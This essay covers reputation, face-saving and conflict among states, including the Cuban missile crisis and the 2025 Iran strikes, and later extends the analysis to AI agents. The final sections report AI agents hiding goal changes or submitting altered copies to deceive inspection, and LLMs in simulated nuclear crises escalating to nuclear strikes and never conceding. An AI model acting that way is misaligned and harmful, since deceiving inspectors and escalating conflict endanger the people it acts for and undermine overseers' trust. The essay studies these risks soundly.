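Suppose an outpost is worth almost nothing, fighting for it means a loss of 6, and looking weak would mean a loss of 10 in later disputes. A leader who concedes while others still fight loses 4 more than one who fights. But if all governments stopped fighting over such outposts and stopped treating concessions as a sign of weakness at the same time, each would avoid the loss of 6 from fighting.

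*The Politics of "Credibility"*, in The American Conservative, reports Press's finding that leaders ignored an enemy's past actions when judging that enemy, but assumed the enemy would judge them by their own. If this is generally true, the assumption is mistaken, and a leader could safely ignore it without waiting for others to do the same. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results suggest that ignoring it would be risky, at least for a country that gives way completely.

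A single leader can still influence which disputes others treat as tests. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo suggest that a president should appear fully resolved when backing down is not an option, but leave more room to retreat when the country's commitment is less clear.

### When both rivals invest

Investing in reputation may also fail because the other side does the same. In Abreu and Gul's bargaining model, if one side has a 5 percent chance of being obstinate and an otherwise identical opponent has a 1 percent chance, the opponent concedes immediately four times out of five.

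Suppose that two governments each start at 1 percent, that winning is worth 10 more than conceding, and that either can raise its figure to 5 percent by fighting a small war in which it loses 3. If only one does this, it gains 8 on average in the dispute, or 5 after subtracting its loss in the war. If both do it, they are evenly matched again, and neither can expect to do better in the dispute than by conceding on the first day. That was also true before the wars, so each is worse off by 3.

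If each government must decide without knowing what the other will do, one solution has each fight its small war 62.5 percent of the time. Both then fight their small wars about 39 percent of the time, and the losses exactly cancel the average gain from having the better reputation. In this example, a government that expects its rival to fight a small war should hold back, but neither can be sure that the other will fight.

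Evidence from real rivalries suggests that governments often do not hold back. Russell Leng studied repeated crises between the Soviet Union and the United States, Egypt and Israel, and India and Pakistan. He found that governments repeated coercive tactics that had worked and tried harsher ones when coercion had failed. Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic found that among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down were more likely to start a later dispute. One side's success can therefore give the other a reason to fight for its own reputation later.

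Reputations cancel out in this way only when both governments want the same thing. If each wants only to keep its own territory, both can benefit from a reputation for defending it. Both may also deter third countries, even if neither gains an advantage over the other.

### Does a reputation for aggression provoke conflict?

Crescenzi and colleagues think a violent reputation makes war more likely. To test this, they scored each state's past dealings with third countries from 1817 to 2000. Dealings with a third country counted for more if that country resembled the observing state in power and foreign policy. In their example, North Korea would learn more from how the United States treats Iraq than from how the United States treats Canada.

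Wars were more likely to break out when one of the two states had a hostile record with countries like the other. The pair's own history mattered too. A history halfway between neutral and the most hostile possible score is associated with nearly three times the estimated risk of war.

Crescenzi and colleagues accept that past fights reveal each side's resolve, which should make it easier to find a bargain. But they argue that those fights also convince each side that the other cannot be trusted to keep a bargain, and this lack of trust is Fearon's other main explanation for war. Leaders come to rely on coercion, and the people who keep them in office start to see compromise as weakness. They call the result "an upward spiral of escalation."

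Crescenzi and colleagues' scores measure how often a state was in disputes and how severe the disputes were, but not who started them or who gave way. A peaceful country that its neighbors kept attacking would look hostile. In one additional test, which separated the start of a dispute from its escalation to war, reputation had no significant effect on escalation. The researchers had reasons to prefer their main results, but the evidence that violent states fight more wars is much stronger than the evidence that their reputations cause those wars.

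One result does not fit their argument well. In the student article *The Beholders of Time*, Lawrence expected wars to last longer when the state that started them had a reputation for aggression, but found that they were shorter.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's findings and those of Crescenzi and colleagues can both be right, because refusing to yield is different from picking fights. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) contrasts bargaining by threat with reassurance, in which states try to show that their goals are compatible. The two approaches can conflict, because a government that goes to war over a minor dispute may convince its rivals that it will not back down, but also gives them reason to think it will fight them over minor disputes. Huth's finding that bullying did harm in later crises fits this explanation.

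Governments can also invest in being trusted. Crescenzi argues in a later book that reputations for cooperation and reliability make future cooperation more likely. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that countries that honor their alliances attract more partners and get better terms from them. Honoring an alliance sometimes means going to war, but the ally's safety is then part of the issue stake, so a government does not have to justify the whole loss by reputation alone.

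## How can both sides stop without losing face?

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that countries that give way outright face more challenges afterward, presumably because rivals take the concession as a sign of weakness. A government that wants to end a dispute can try to hide the concession from rivals or give them another explanation for it.

### The secret part of the Cuban missile deal

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. To settle the crisis, he promised not to invade Cuba and agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. For about twenty-five years, the official American story was that he had conceded only the promise not to invade.

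The United States had 15 obsolete Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) recounts that American officials discussed withdrawing them in 1961 but decided against it after a tense summit with Nikita Khrushchev, because doing so "might seem a sign of weakness." Khrushchev saw the missiles more as an insult than as a military threat. Apart from reputation, therefore, the missiles mattered little to either government.

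On 26 October 1962, Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. He then read a newspaper column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, which proposed trading them for the US Jupiter missiles in Turkey as "a face-saving agreement." He sent a second letter demanding that the Jupiters be removed too, and had Radio Moscow broadcast it. Kennedy could no longer accept the trade openly without seeming to yield to a public demand.

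Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to answer only the first letter, but he kept coming back to the trade. On Saturday Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. That evening Kennedy sent Khrushchev a formal letter in which he promised not to invade and did not mention Turkey. He also sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

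According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow about the meeting, published by the National Security Archive, Robert Kennedy said that the president could settle the question of Turkey but that his greatest difficulty was "the public discussion" of it. He said that NATO had formally approved the Jupiters, that announcing their removal would split the alliance, and that the United States would need four or five months to take them out. According to McGeorge Bundy, Robert Kennedy had instructions to add that the assurance would be void if the Soviets ever referred to it. Khrushchev therefore had good reason to keep quiet at least until the Jupiters were gone.

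Khrushchev accepted on Sunday, and the United States dismantled the Jupiters the following April. Khrushchev tried to confirm the trade in a private letter, but Robert Kennedy handed it back. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) quotes his explanation that such a document "could cause irreparable harm to my political career in the future." The secrecy protected the Kennedys' standing with American voters as well as the alliance.

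It is hard to say how much the secret offer mattered. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein think it worked where threats alone might have failed, because it gave Khrushchev something to gain and made withdrawing less painful. But he had other reasons to settle quickly. His troops had shot down the plane against his orders, and Fidel Castro was urging him to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. Some historians think he had decided to accept the public terms before he heard about the private ones.

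The arrangement also did much more for Kennedy's reputation than for Khrushchev's. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, recalled that Khrushchev was supposed to be able to tell his colleagues that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. In public he could point only to the American promise not to invade Cuba. Castro felt that the Soviets had abandoned Cuba. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power two years later, and the Cuban retreat was one of their complaints.

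### Why a private threat can be enough

Many theorists have argued that leaders should make threats in public, because the audience costs of backing down make those threats more believable. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, points out that a public threat makes it harder for the government receiving it to give way, because that government has a domestic audience too.

Suppose a government holds something worth 10. If it resists a real threat, it loses 40. If it gives way privately, it loses 10, and if it gives way publicly, it loses another 20 at home. It should therefore yield to a private threat if it thinks the threat is more than 25 percent likely to be real, but to a public threat only if it thinks the chance is above 75 percent.

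A private threat that few people would believe can therefore work as well as a public one that everybody believes. This is Kurizaki's main result, and it fits the Saturday meeting well. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that if the United States bombed the missile sites, the Soviets would undoubtedly hit back in Europe. As Lebow and Stein note, this admission made the American threat less believable. But Kennedy was also making it easier for Khrushchev to yield.

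Making a threat public may not add much credibility. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* describes an experiment in which 1,203 Americans judged how likely a country was to stand firm in imaginary crises. Public and private threats both made the country seem more resolute, and public ones worked only slightly better. The experiment did not test the other half of Kurizaki's argument, that leaders find it easier to give way in private.

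### Soviet pilots over Korea

Enemies sometimes keep each other's secrets even while fighting. From November 1950 until the end of the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. According to Lawfare, American officials detected them and kept it secret for about half a century.

In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and his later book *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep the war limited. If the American public had learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, hawks would have demanded retaliation, and Truman would have looked weak if he had refused. Because he said nothing, he had no public challenge to answer. American officials may also have wanted to hide how they knew about the pilots, so fear of escalation may not have been their only motive.

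The silence kept a second dispute, between two nuclear powers, from starting in public. It worked only because both governments wanted it, since either could have exposed the Soviet pilots at any time. It did not help to end the war, which went on for more than two and a half years after the pilots arrived.

### What later presidents learned from Cuba

Kennedy kept the trade secret and, within hours of Khrushchev's announcement, told former presidents that he had rejected it. He then helped two journalist friends write an account of the crisis for The Saturday Evening Post (1962). The article described the two powers as standing "eyeball to eyeball" until the Soviets blinked. It also quoted an unnamed official who accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich" because he had favored trading bases. According to the historian Gregg Herken, Kennedy had written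 that line into the draft himself.

The famous "eyeball to eyeball" confrontation at sea during the Cuban missile crisis never happened. Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that Khrushchev had turned his missile ships around more than a day before it supposedly took place. Robert Kennedy's diary recorded the trade of American missiles in Turkey for Soviet missiles in Cuba, but Sorensen cut that part from the version published in 1969 and did not admit this until 1989.

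Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson and the Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022) argues that this false story encouraged a generation of American leaders to rely on force rather than negotiation. Vietnam is the usual example. Clark Clifford, who replaced McNamara as defense secretary, wrote that the war's architects were "deeply influenced by the lessons of the Cuban missile crisis." Dobbs also describes the historian Eliot Cohen's argument that success in Cuba made these architects overconfident. They thought carefully controlled bombing would send Hanoi a signal, as the blockade had sent one to Khrushchev.

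But the cover story can't have fooled most of these men. McNamara, Bundy and Rusk were all in the room when Kennedy decided to offer to withdraw the Jupiters, so if Cuba made them overconfident, it did so even though they knew about the concession. George Ball, who later argued against the war, was there too. Johnson is more likely to have learned the wrong lesson, because he was not in the room and Bundy believed that nobody who was there had told anyone else.

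Dobbs thinks American leaders drew the wrong lesson again before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when George W. Bush praised Kennedy's willingness to use force. The missile trade had been public for more than a decade by then, so its earlier secrecy does little to explain why they would have drawn that lesson.

Leslie Gelb makes a more convincing case about politics at home in *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an interview with Gwertzman. He thinks the popular belief that Kennedy gave up nothing made it harder for later presidents to compromise with enemies such as Iran and the Taliban. A president who offered a trade would look weak compared with Kennedy, who had supposedly refused one.

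Kennedy's secret was also unusually easy to keep, because only nine Americans knew it at first and the trade was simple. A report on a Tufts University event about the 2025 Ukraine negotiations warns that when talks stay secret for too long, people at home may feel blindsided by the deal and refuse to ratify it. Opponents can also leak parts of the deal or make up false details.

### Letting a mediator or a court take the blame

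Many concessions, such as withdrawing from a town, are too visible to hide, but a government may be able to say that someone else made the decision.

Beardsley (2010), in *Pain, pressure and political cover*, argues that governments often want mediators to help them stop fighting without losing face. A mediator can make it less clear who is responsible for a disappointing result, or signal to voters that compromise was wise. The neutral commission that took charge of the disputed prisoners in Korea gave both sides some political cover.

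Courts can give leaders stronger political cover because they issue orders. *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (Allee and Huth 2006) compared leaders who took territorial disputes to international courts or arbitrators with leaders who negotiated directly. Leaders were more likely to choose a legal ruling when they faced strong opposition at home and when the public cared a lot about the territory. This is good evidence that leaders want cover, but weaker evidence that it works, because the study didn't examine how voters or rivals reacted.

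In principle, a court ruling should also protect a government's reputation abroad. In an earlier example, giving up a minor outpost cut observers' estimate of the chance that a government was resolute from 50 to 14 percent. Suppose instead that a court orders the government to leave, and 80 percent of resolute governments and 95 percent of irresolute ones would obey. If the government obeys, the estimate falls only to 46 percent. Rivals could still treat the decision to go to court as the real concession, so a ruling protects a government's reputation most if the government agreed to accept rulings before the dispute began.

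A leader must also be able to obey the ruling and stay in power. In 1977 arbitrators awarded three islands near the tip of South America to Chile. Argentina's military rulers rejected the decision, and by December 1978 the two countries were on the verge of war. They then accepted mediation by Pope John Paul II. The treaty they signed in 1984 still gave Chile the islands but limited its rights in the surrounding waters, and Argentine voters approved it by a large majority. The pope's mediation made the loss of the islands easier to accept, though Argentina had also lost the Falklands War and returned to democracy by then.

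Mediated agreements may be less durable than those reached without a mediator. *Agreement without peace* (Beardsley, 2008), a study of international crises from 1918 to 2001, argues that mediators help the two sides find terms but can also create artificial reasons to accept them, such as pressure or aid. When the mediator loses interest, those reasons disappear and the dispute may start again. This should be less of a problem when the mediator supplies only an excuse for making a concession, because a government no longer needs the excuse once it has conceded.

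### Giving a better reason

A leader who can't blame anyone else can still choose how to explain a concession. In *Can China Back Down*, Quek and Johnston (2018) tested several explanations in a 2015 survey experiment in China about an imaginary conflict with Japan. Respondents were more willing to accept restraint if the government threatened economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, accepted United Nations mediation, or emphasized the economic harm of war.

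Backing down in the face of American military threats did not help and may have made people more hostile, even though yielding to a much stronger country might seem excusable. The threats would have made the concession look forced, which was also Mao's objection to accepting terms under American bombing in 1952.

*To war or not to war* (2025), a study of Japanese opinion, points out that earlier experiments relied mostly on Americans, who may have no direct connection to the dispute they read about. The Chinese results are therefore useful, but they cover only domestic opinion. A reason for backing down that satisfies the public at home may do harm abroad. If a Chinese leader says that war would damage the economy too much, Japan may conclude that it can press harder next time. Accepting mediation reveals less, because a government willing to fight might accept it too.

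Leaders can also replace a threatened action with a milder one. In *Backing up, not backing down* (2019), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg notes that most research on audience costs compares leaders who carry out a threat with leaders who make one and do nothing. Leaders often do something in between, such as imposing sanctions after threatening force. He argues that voters punish this less than inaction because it seems less inconsistent, and his survey experiments support him. A foreign rival might be less impressed, since it would know it had avoided the threatened attack.

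An opponent can help by changing how it words its demands. *Untying Hands* (Quek, 2021) describes disputes in which one state publicly commits to standing firm and the other looks for ways to free it from that commitment. Robert Kennedy did something similar for Khrushchev when he asked for an answer by the next day but called this "a request, and not an ultimatum." Dobrynin replied that his government would never accept an ultimatum. Both men knew what would probably happen if no answer came, but the wording let Khrushchev respond to a request instead of giving in to an ultimatum.

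### Fourteen bombs and fourteen missiles

Two governments can also end a fight with an exchange of strikes that each describes differently. On 21 June 2025, after more than a week of war between Israel and Iran, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Two days later Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) reports that Iran retaliated against the Americans by firing one missile for each bomb they had dropped. The institute thinks Iranian leaders were trying to restore deterrence without escalating the conflict further. Matching the number let them tell Iranians they had answered the attack in full. Iran also gave advance warning, so the Americans had time to protect the base. Nobody was hurt, so President Trump had no deaths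 to avenge.

Trump called Iran's counterstrike on a U.S. base "very weak" and thanked Iran for the "early notice," according to CBS News' *Trump says Iran gave "early notice" about counterstrikes on U.S. base*. Hours later he announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel. WHYY's *Trump holds out reported Israel-Iran ceasefire deal as validation* reports that his press secretary celebrated the "obliteration" of Iran's nuclear program. Iran's leaders also claimed victory.

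Unlike Kennedy, Trump revealed the arrangement almost at once. TRT World (2025) reports that at a rally in July, he said Iran had called to ask for 14 shots in return for 14 bombs and he had told them to go ahead. He probably embellished this, since Iran's warning seems to have gone through Qatar. But his mockery did not break the ceasefire. Perhaps Iran's leaders cared mainly about an audience at home that did not believe Trump. The strike on Al Udeid gave them a way to stop fighting, but the damage Iran was suffering may have mattered more, since Israeli planes were flying over the country almost unopposed.

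A strike like this can easily go wrong. In January 2020 Iran gave warning before it fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. No Americans died, but more than a hundred suffered brain injuries. Hours later an Iranian air defense crew, on alert for an American response, shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people aboard.

The 2025 ceasefire also settled very little. Iran would stop first and Israel 12 hours later, according to Fortune's *Trump announces phased-in ceasefire between Iran and Israel* (2025), but the agreement did not settle what Iran could do with its nuclear program, the question that had brought them to war. Because the terms were so limited, both sides could claim success. They still disagreed about the nuclear program, however, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. A more detailed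 agreement might have lasted longer, but it would have shown more clearly who had given way, and the two sides might never have signed it.

### When the other side wants a humiliation

In all these cases, the opponent was willing to let the other side save face, but some opponents are not. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary's leaders wanted a war with Serbia and wrote an ultimatum they expected it to reject. Serbia accepted most of the demands in a conciliatory reply, but Austria-Hungary broke off relations the same day.

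When Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany read Serbia's reply three days later, he thought Austria had won a great moral victory and no longer had any reason for war. He still wanted the Austrian army to occupy Belgrade for a while, so that Austria's honor would be visibly satisfied. Austria declared war that day.

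## Would an AI agent without pride still fight for its reputation?

The Kaiser wanted Austrian troops in Belgrade to satisfy Austria's honor, but an AI agent might have no sense of honor. AI agents are programs that people have begun to let buy, sell and negotiate on their behalf. They are usually built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text. If small disputes became destructive because of pride, handing them to AI agents would solve much of the problem.

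Models of reputation suggest that it would, because the players in them fight without any emotion. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary store fights only to protect later profits. It imitates a tough store, which doesn't have to exist as long as rivals think it might. An agent that cared only about its own returns would follow the same strategy.

### Four conditions

Such an agent has reason to fight over something small if it has a lasting identity, others see its record, it expects more disputes, and others are unsure what type of agent it is. (The fight must also cost less than it protects.)

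An agent without a lasting identity can give way in a dispute and return under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models agents that sell services and may cheat their customers. Reputation does less to keep these agents honest when they can easily replace an identity and quickly rebuild a record. Likewise, a reputation for resolve should give an agent less reason to fight when it can easily start over. If giving way would lose an agent 10 units in later disputes, but starting over would lose it only 3, its reputational stake is at most 3. Those 3 units must include what it loses before its new identity is feared.

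Fighting deters nobody if nobody sees the agent's record. If others see it imperfectly, a reputation can deter them for a while, but Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that a player cannot keep up a reputation for noncredible behavior forever under such monitoring.

An agent that expects no later disputes gains nothing from a reputation for fighting, so it gives way, like the chain store in the last town. An agent whose owner will retire it next week therefore has little reason to fight now, unless its replacement will use the same name.

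Finally, if others know exactly what type of agent the AI is, Selten's argument applies unless the disputes have no known end. In that case, everyone may expect the agent to fight as long as it has never given way, and that expectation can sustain itself without doubt about the agent's type.

### What pride adds

Proud people sometimes fight when nobody is watching or when they will never meet the opponent again. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues tested this with anonymous players in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023). One player proposed an even split or an 80–20 split in their own favor, and the other could refuse. Proposers learned only their own total points, and only after all 48 games, so nobody could build a reputation for toughness.

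When a refusal left both players with nothing, people refused 33.3 percent of the unfair offers. An agent that maximized its own returns would have refused none. But when the proposer kept their share even if the offer was refused, people refused only 6.5 percent, even though they reported more anger. Most of the refusals in the first case therefore seem to have been attempts to punish the proposer or even out the result, and wounded pride alone explains few of them.

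Other researchers disagree. Buskens and colleagues cite experiments in which people refused offers about as often when refusing did the proposer no harm, and *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* argues that emotion alone can make people refuse. People also refuse significantly less often when they think the offer comes from a computer, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. People might therefore bring less pride to a dispute with an AI agent, though this could change if the agent talks like a person.

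An agent without pride would not fight on as Hitler did in the last weeks of the war, or refuse to make way for a man who had not insulted it, as the Michigan students did. It could still reason as Mao did in July 1952, or as McNaughton did about Vietnam, because both were predicting what others would do next. Among states, this kind of reasoning is probably a larger part of the problem than pride.

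An AI agent without pride might even have reason to acquire something like it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) quotes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's suggestion that an agent could rewrite its goals to include taking revenge even when doing so harms the agent, then show those goals to its opponents. In the paper's example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has changed its goals so that it finds any share below $80 unbearable, the other will probably accept $20. If both have done so, they get nothing.

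Miller and colleagues also suggest that an agent's reputation would matter less if it could rewrite its goals. After breaking a promise, the agent could change itself so that others trust it again, and it would then lose less by breaking the promise. An agent that has backed down could presumably make its threats credible again in the same way.

### How AI agents' incentives differ

| | People and states | AI agents | Likely effect on an agent's reputational stake |
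|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares a record | One person or government | Perhaps thousands of copies | Higher |
| What others can look up | Memories and partial archives | Possibly every offer and concession | Higher |
| Starting afresh | Slow or impossible | Possibly as easy as opening an account | Lower |
| Proving resolve | Mostly through behavior | Perhaps by showing code or reasoning | Lower, if the proof is reliable |

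The last column is an argument from the models, not evidence about real agents.

*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) notes that an agent can do many jobs at once because its owner can copy it for little more than the price of computing power. Suppose that copies of a purchasing agent have given way in 100 of their 1,000 disputes so far, and that 5,000 more disputes lie ahead, worth $100 each. Giving way once more raises their concession rate from 10 to 10.09 percent. If counterparts respond by pushing harder, and the copies lose an extra 0.09 percent of the disputes ahead, they lose about $450 in total. The copy in the current dispute may therefore have reason to fight much harder than the $100 at stake would justify.

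But a long record makes each new concession less informative. If the copies had already conceded in 10,000 of 100,000 disputes, one more concession would lose them less than $5. The pressure to stand firm should be greatest when the record is short and many disputes are still to come, such as just after a company releases a new model.

Counterparts must also decide whose record they are looking at. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that there is no sure way to tell one agent from thousands of structurally identical ones, so one copy's concession could count against them all. Yet those copies may have very different instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites research in which the results of delegated bargaining varied substantially with the person the agent represented. A concession may therefore reflect that person more than the model.

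*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes permanent digital identifiers for agents, with cryptographic records of their misbehavior. A similar system could record every concession, which would make secret trades like Kennedy's much harder. Counterparts might also see from the record that an agent gives way over $5 but never over $500. They would then learn little from a small concession about how firm the agent would be in a large dispute.

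Even a complete record of an agent's behavior is useless if its owner can abandon the name attached to it. Gatta and colleagues make this point about blockchains, where anyone can read an agent's history but new identities are easy to create. Owners could drop every name under which an agent had backed down and keep the ones under which it had stood firm. Counterparts would then have good reason to distrust a short record with no concessions.

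### Where reputation fits among the causes of conflict

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) extend Fearon's explanations for war to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They call a conflict costly if another outcome would have been better for everyone involved.

They take two causes of conflict from Fearon: private information and the inability to commit to a settlement. They add miscoordination, for example when agents commit to demands that turn out to be incompatible. In a separate group of cases, at least one agent prefers conflict to any settlement the other would accept, perhaps out of spite.

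Reputation causes conflict mainly through private information, as in Fearon's account. But it can also cause miscoordination, since two agents known for never yielding have in effect made incompatible commitments. The version of Fearon's $100 example in which onlookers punish compromise is harder to classify. No public split was better for both states than war, but both would have preferred a secret split. So the war was wasteful in this sense only if the states could have made a secret deal.

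Clifton and colleagues see some reason for optimism, because AGIs might let counterparts inspect copies of them, or build successors designed to keep a treaty. But AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can do either. An agent that stops to make itself more transparent may also fall behind a rival. They warn that partial progress could make matters worse, since agents whose threats are more credible may make more threats.

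### Showing resolve instead of fighting

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study a country that could prevent a war by proving its strength, but only by exposing a weak point. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and each would suffer losses worth 10 in a war. The second country would win 80 percent of the time if its army is strong and 30 percent if it is weak. It therefore needs at least 70 to settle if strong, and 20 if weak.

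The first country thinks the second country's army is 80 percent likely to be weak, so it offers 20. This offer gets it 66 on average, while a safe offer of 70 would leave it with 30. If the army is strong, the countries fight, and the first gets 10 on average while the second gets 70.

Inspectors could establish that the second country's army is strong, but they would also find its weak point. A sneak attack there would take 30 from the second country and leave it with 40, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

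With conditional disclosure, the second country lets the inspectors in only if the first has already bound itself to give a strong opponent 80 and not to attack the weak point. Each then gets 10 more than it would from war. A weak country could not get the same terms, because the inspectors would see that it was weak.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with this ability always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning no other outcome would be better for everyone. Computer programs could reach it by reading each other's code. Each would reveal its secrets and keep the bargain if the other did the same, and otherwise punish the other without revealing anything. A peaceful solution therefore exists, but agents could still settle on a different one.

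If agents could prove their resolve by showing their code, they would have less need to fight over small things. But agents that bluff would be worse off. An ordinary chain store, for example, profits only while its rivals are unsure whether it is tough, so it would want to hide its code. If tough stores had already shown theirs, though, rivals would take its refusal as a sign of weakness, so it might do best to show them fake code.

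DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that it is hard to show that the code an agent shares really governs its behavior. They suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the agents have agreed to reveal. This protects the agents' secrets but doesn't prove that the copies are genuine. An agent could submit an altered copy, or keep a different version of itself running elsewhere. Miller and colleagues add that an agent could change its goals but hide a mechanism that later changes them back.

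A trusted company that hosted both agents could vouch for the copies, but both sides would then depend on it. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that no existing AI system had the transparency their result requires.

### Learned pride and borrowed pride

LLMs learn from human writing, which is full of warnings that weakness invites attack. An agent might repeat this reasoning in a dispute that meets none of the four conditions. Clifton and colleagues warn that AI systems could pick up people's biases toward conflict from data about human preferences. They also think training agents to beat their opponents, rather than just to do well themselves, could favor spite.

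An AI agent without pride might still act insulted in a quarrel if it is playing the role of a human. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' belongings for a week, and one made up a harmless story about moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects it was playing a human interacting online. But the human writing that LLMs learn from also contains plenty of advice to compromise, and *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that LLMs tended to make concessions.

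Owners may also want firm negotiators, whatever the agents would do by themselves. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes how designers can set an agent's warmth and dominance and hold them steady across many interactions. That would make it easy to build an agent that is actually tough and doesn't have to bluff. Owners may also influence their agents during a negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents bargained more aggressively when their users took part.

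It is less clear that owners would gain from this. In Project Deal, one participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first," but such instructions made no statistically significant difference to prices. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that warm agents did better than cold ones. But Project Deal was a week of trading among colleagues, so a reputation for firmness had little time to help. An owner who hates to look weak may also ask for firmness even if it loses money.

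Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* calls a conflict "unendorsed" if it results from decisions that none of the humans behind the AI systems would approve on reflection. Two owners could cause such a conflict unintentionally if each tells an agent never to back down, because neither knows the other's instructions.

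## Have AI agents fought for reputation in experiments?

AI agents in experiments have formed reputations, exploited each other's reputations and written at length about the danger of looking weak. It is much less clear that any of them fought to protect their reputations. Most of the experiments gave the agents other reasons to fight, and in the most widely reported one, the researcher told some agents that backing down would be disastrous.

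### Rank orders among learning agents

The simplest evidence comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which researchers train several agents together by trial and error. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 separate populations of six agents to play Chicken. The agents were neural networks that did not use language, and their only reward was their own score. The program paired them at random, and each agent chose whether to stand firm or yield, given only its opponent's identity.

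If both agents yielded, neither gained anything. If only one yielded, it lost 2 and the one that stood firm gained 5. If both stood firm, each lost 10.

The agents settled into stable rank orders. In almost every pair, one agent learned to stand firm and the other to yield. The 300 populations produced 248 different orders, so an agent's rank seems to have depended on chance events during training. The orders were self-enforcing because a low-ranking agent that challenged a superior usually lost 10. When the researchers put two trained agents in a group with four untrained ones, the newcomers typically reproduced about 80 percent of the relationships among the agents they had replaced.

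The orders depended on agents recognizing each other. The researchers trained more populations in which agents sometimes saw the wrong identity for their opponent. The more often this happened, the less lopsided the relationships became.

Recognition should also prevent clashes. Suppose agents cannot tell their opponents apart and all stand firm with the same probability *q*. Standing firm then earns 5 − 15*q* on average and yielding earns −2*q*, so the two are equally good when *q* is 5/13. At that rate, about 15 percent of meetings would end in a clash, and the average agent would lose 0.77 per meeting. In a settled rank order, clashes are rare and the average agent gains about 1.5 per meeting. This benefit is calculated from Rachum and colleagues' payoffs, because they measured how lopsided the relationships were but not how often agents clashed.

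These agents benefited from their reputations but did not try to acquire them. Each adjusted to how the others behaved without considering how its own behavior would change what they learned. Other researchers have built agents that consider this, using methods such as LOLA (2018) and M-FOS (2022). Rachum and colleagues suggest that such an agent might learn to act so that others place it high in the order. It would then have a reason to accept early losses, as the chain store does. A population of these agents might take longer to settle down, since each would try to teach the others to yield. Rachum and colleagues left these possibilities for future work.

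### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

LLM agents can explain their choices in words. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three LLMs (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

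On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities, and its choice could differ from its announcement. Each model could see what its opponent had recently announced and done, so the models could build reputations within a game.

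At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and three games reached all-out nuclear war. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, some purely symbolic, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their starting positions, which made up 45 choices, or about 7 percent of the total. After an action at the nuclear level, which could be anything from a warning to a strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

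The models often gave reputational reasons for standing firm. In a game against its own copy, Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." It then chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. Payne suggests that the models may have treated any concession as catastrophic for their reputation. He also suggests that their training may have left them able to escalate but not to give in.

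### A reputation for restraint

The models paid attention to each other's reputations. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would hold back and then did. Its opponents concluded that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of these games against the other models. Payne points out that deterrence theorists assume a state wants its threats to be believed, whereas GPT-5.2 had convinced its opponents that it would stay passive.

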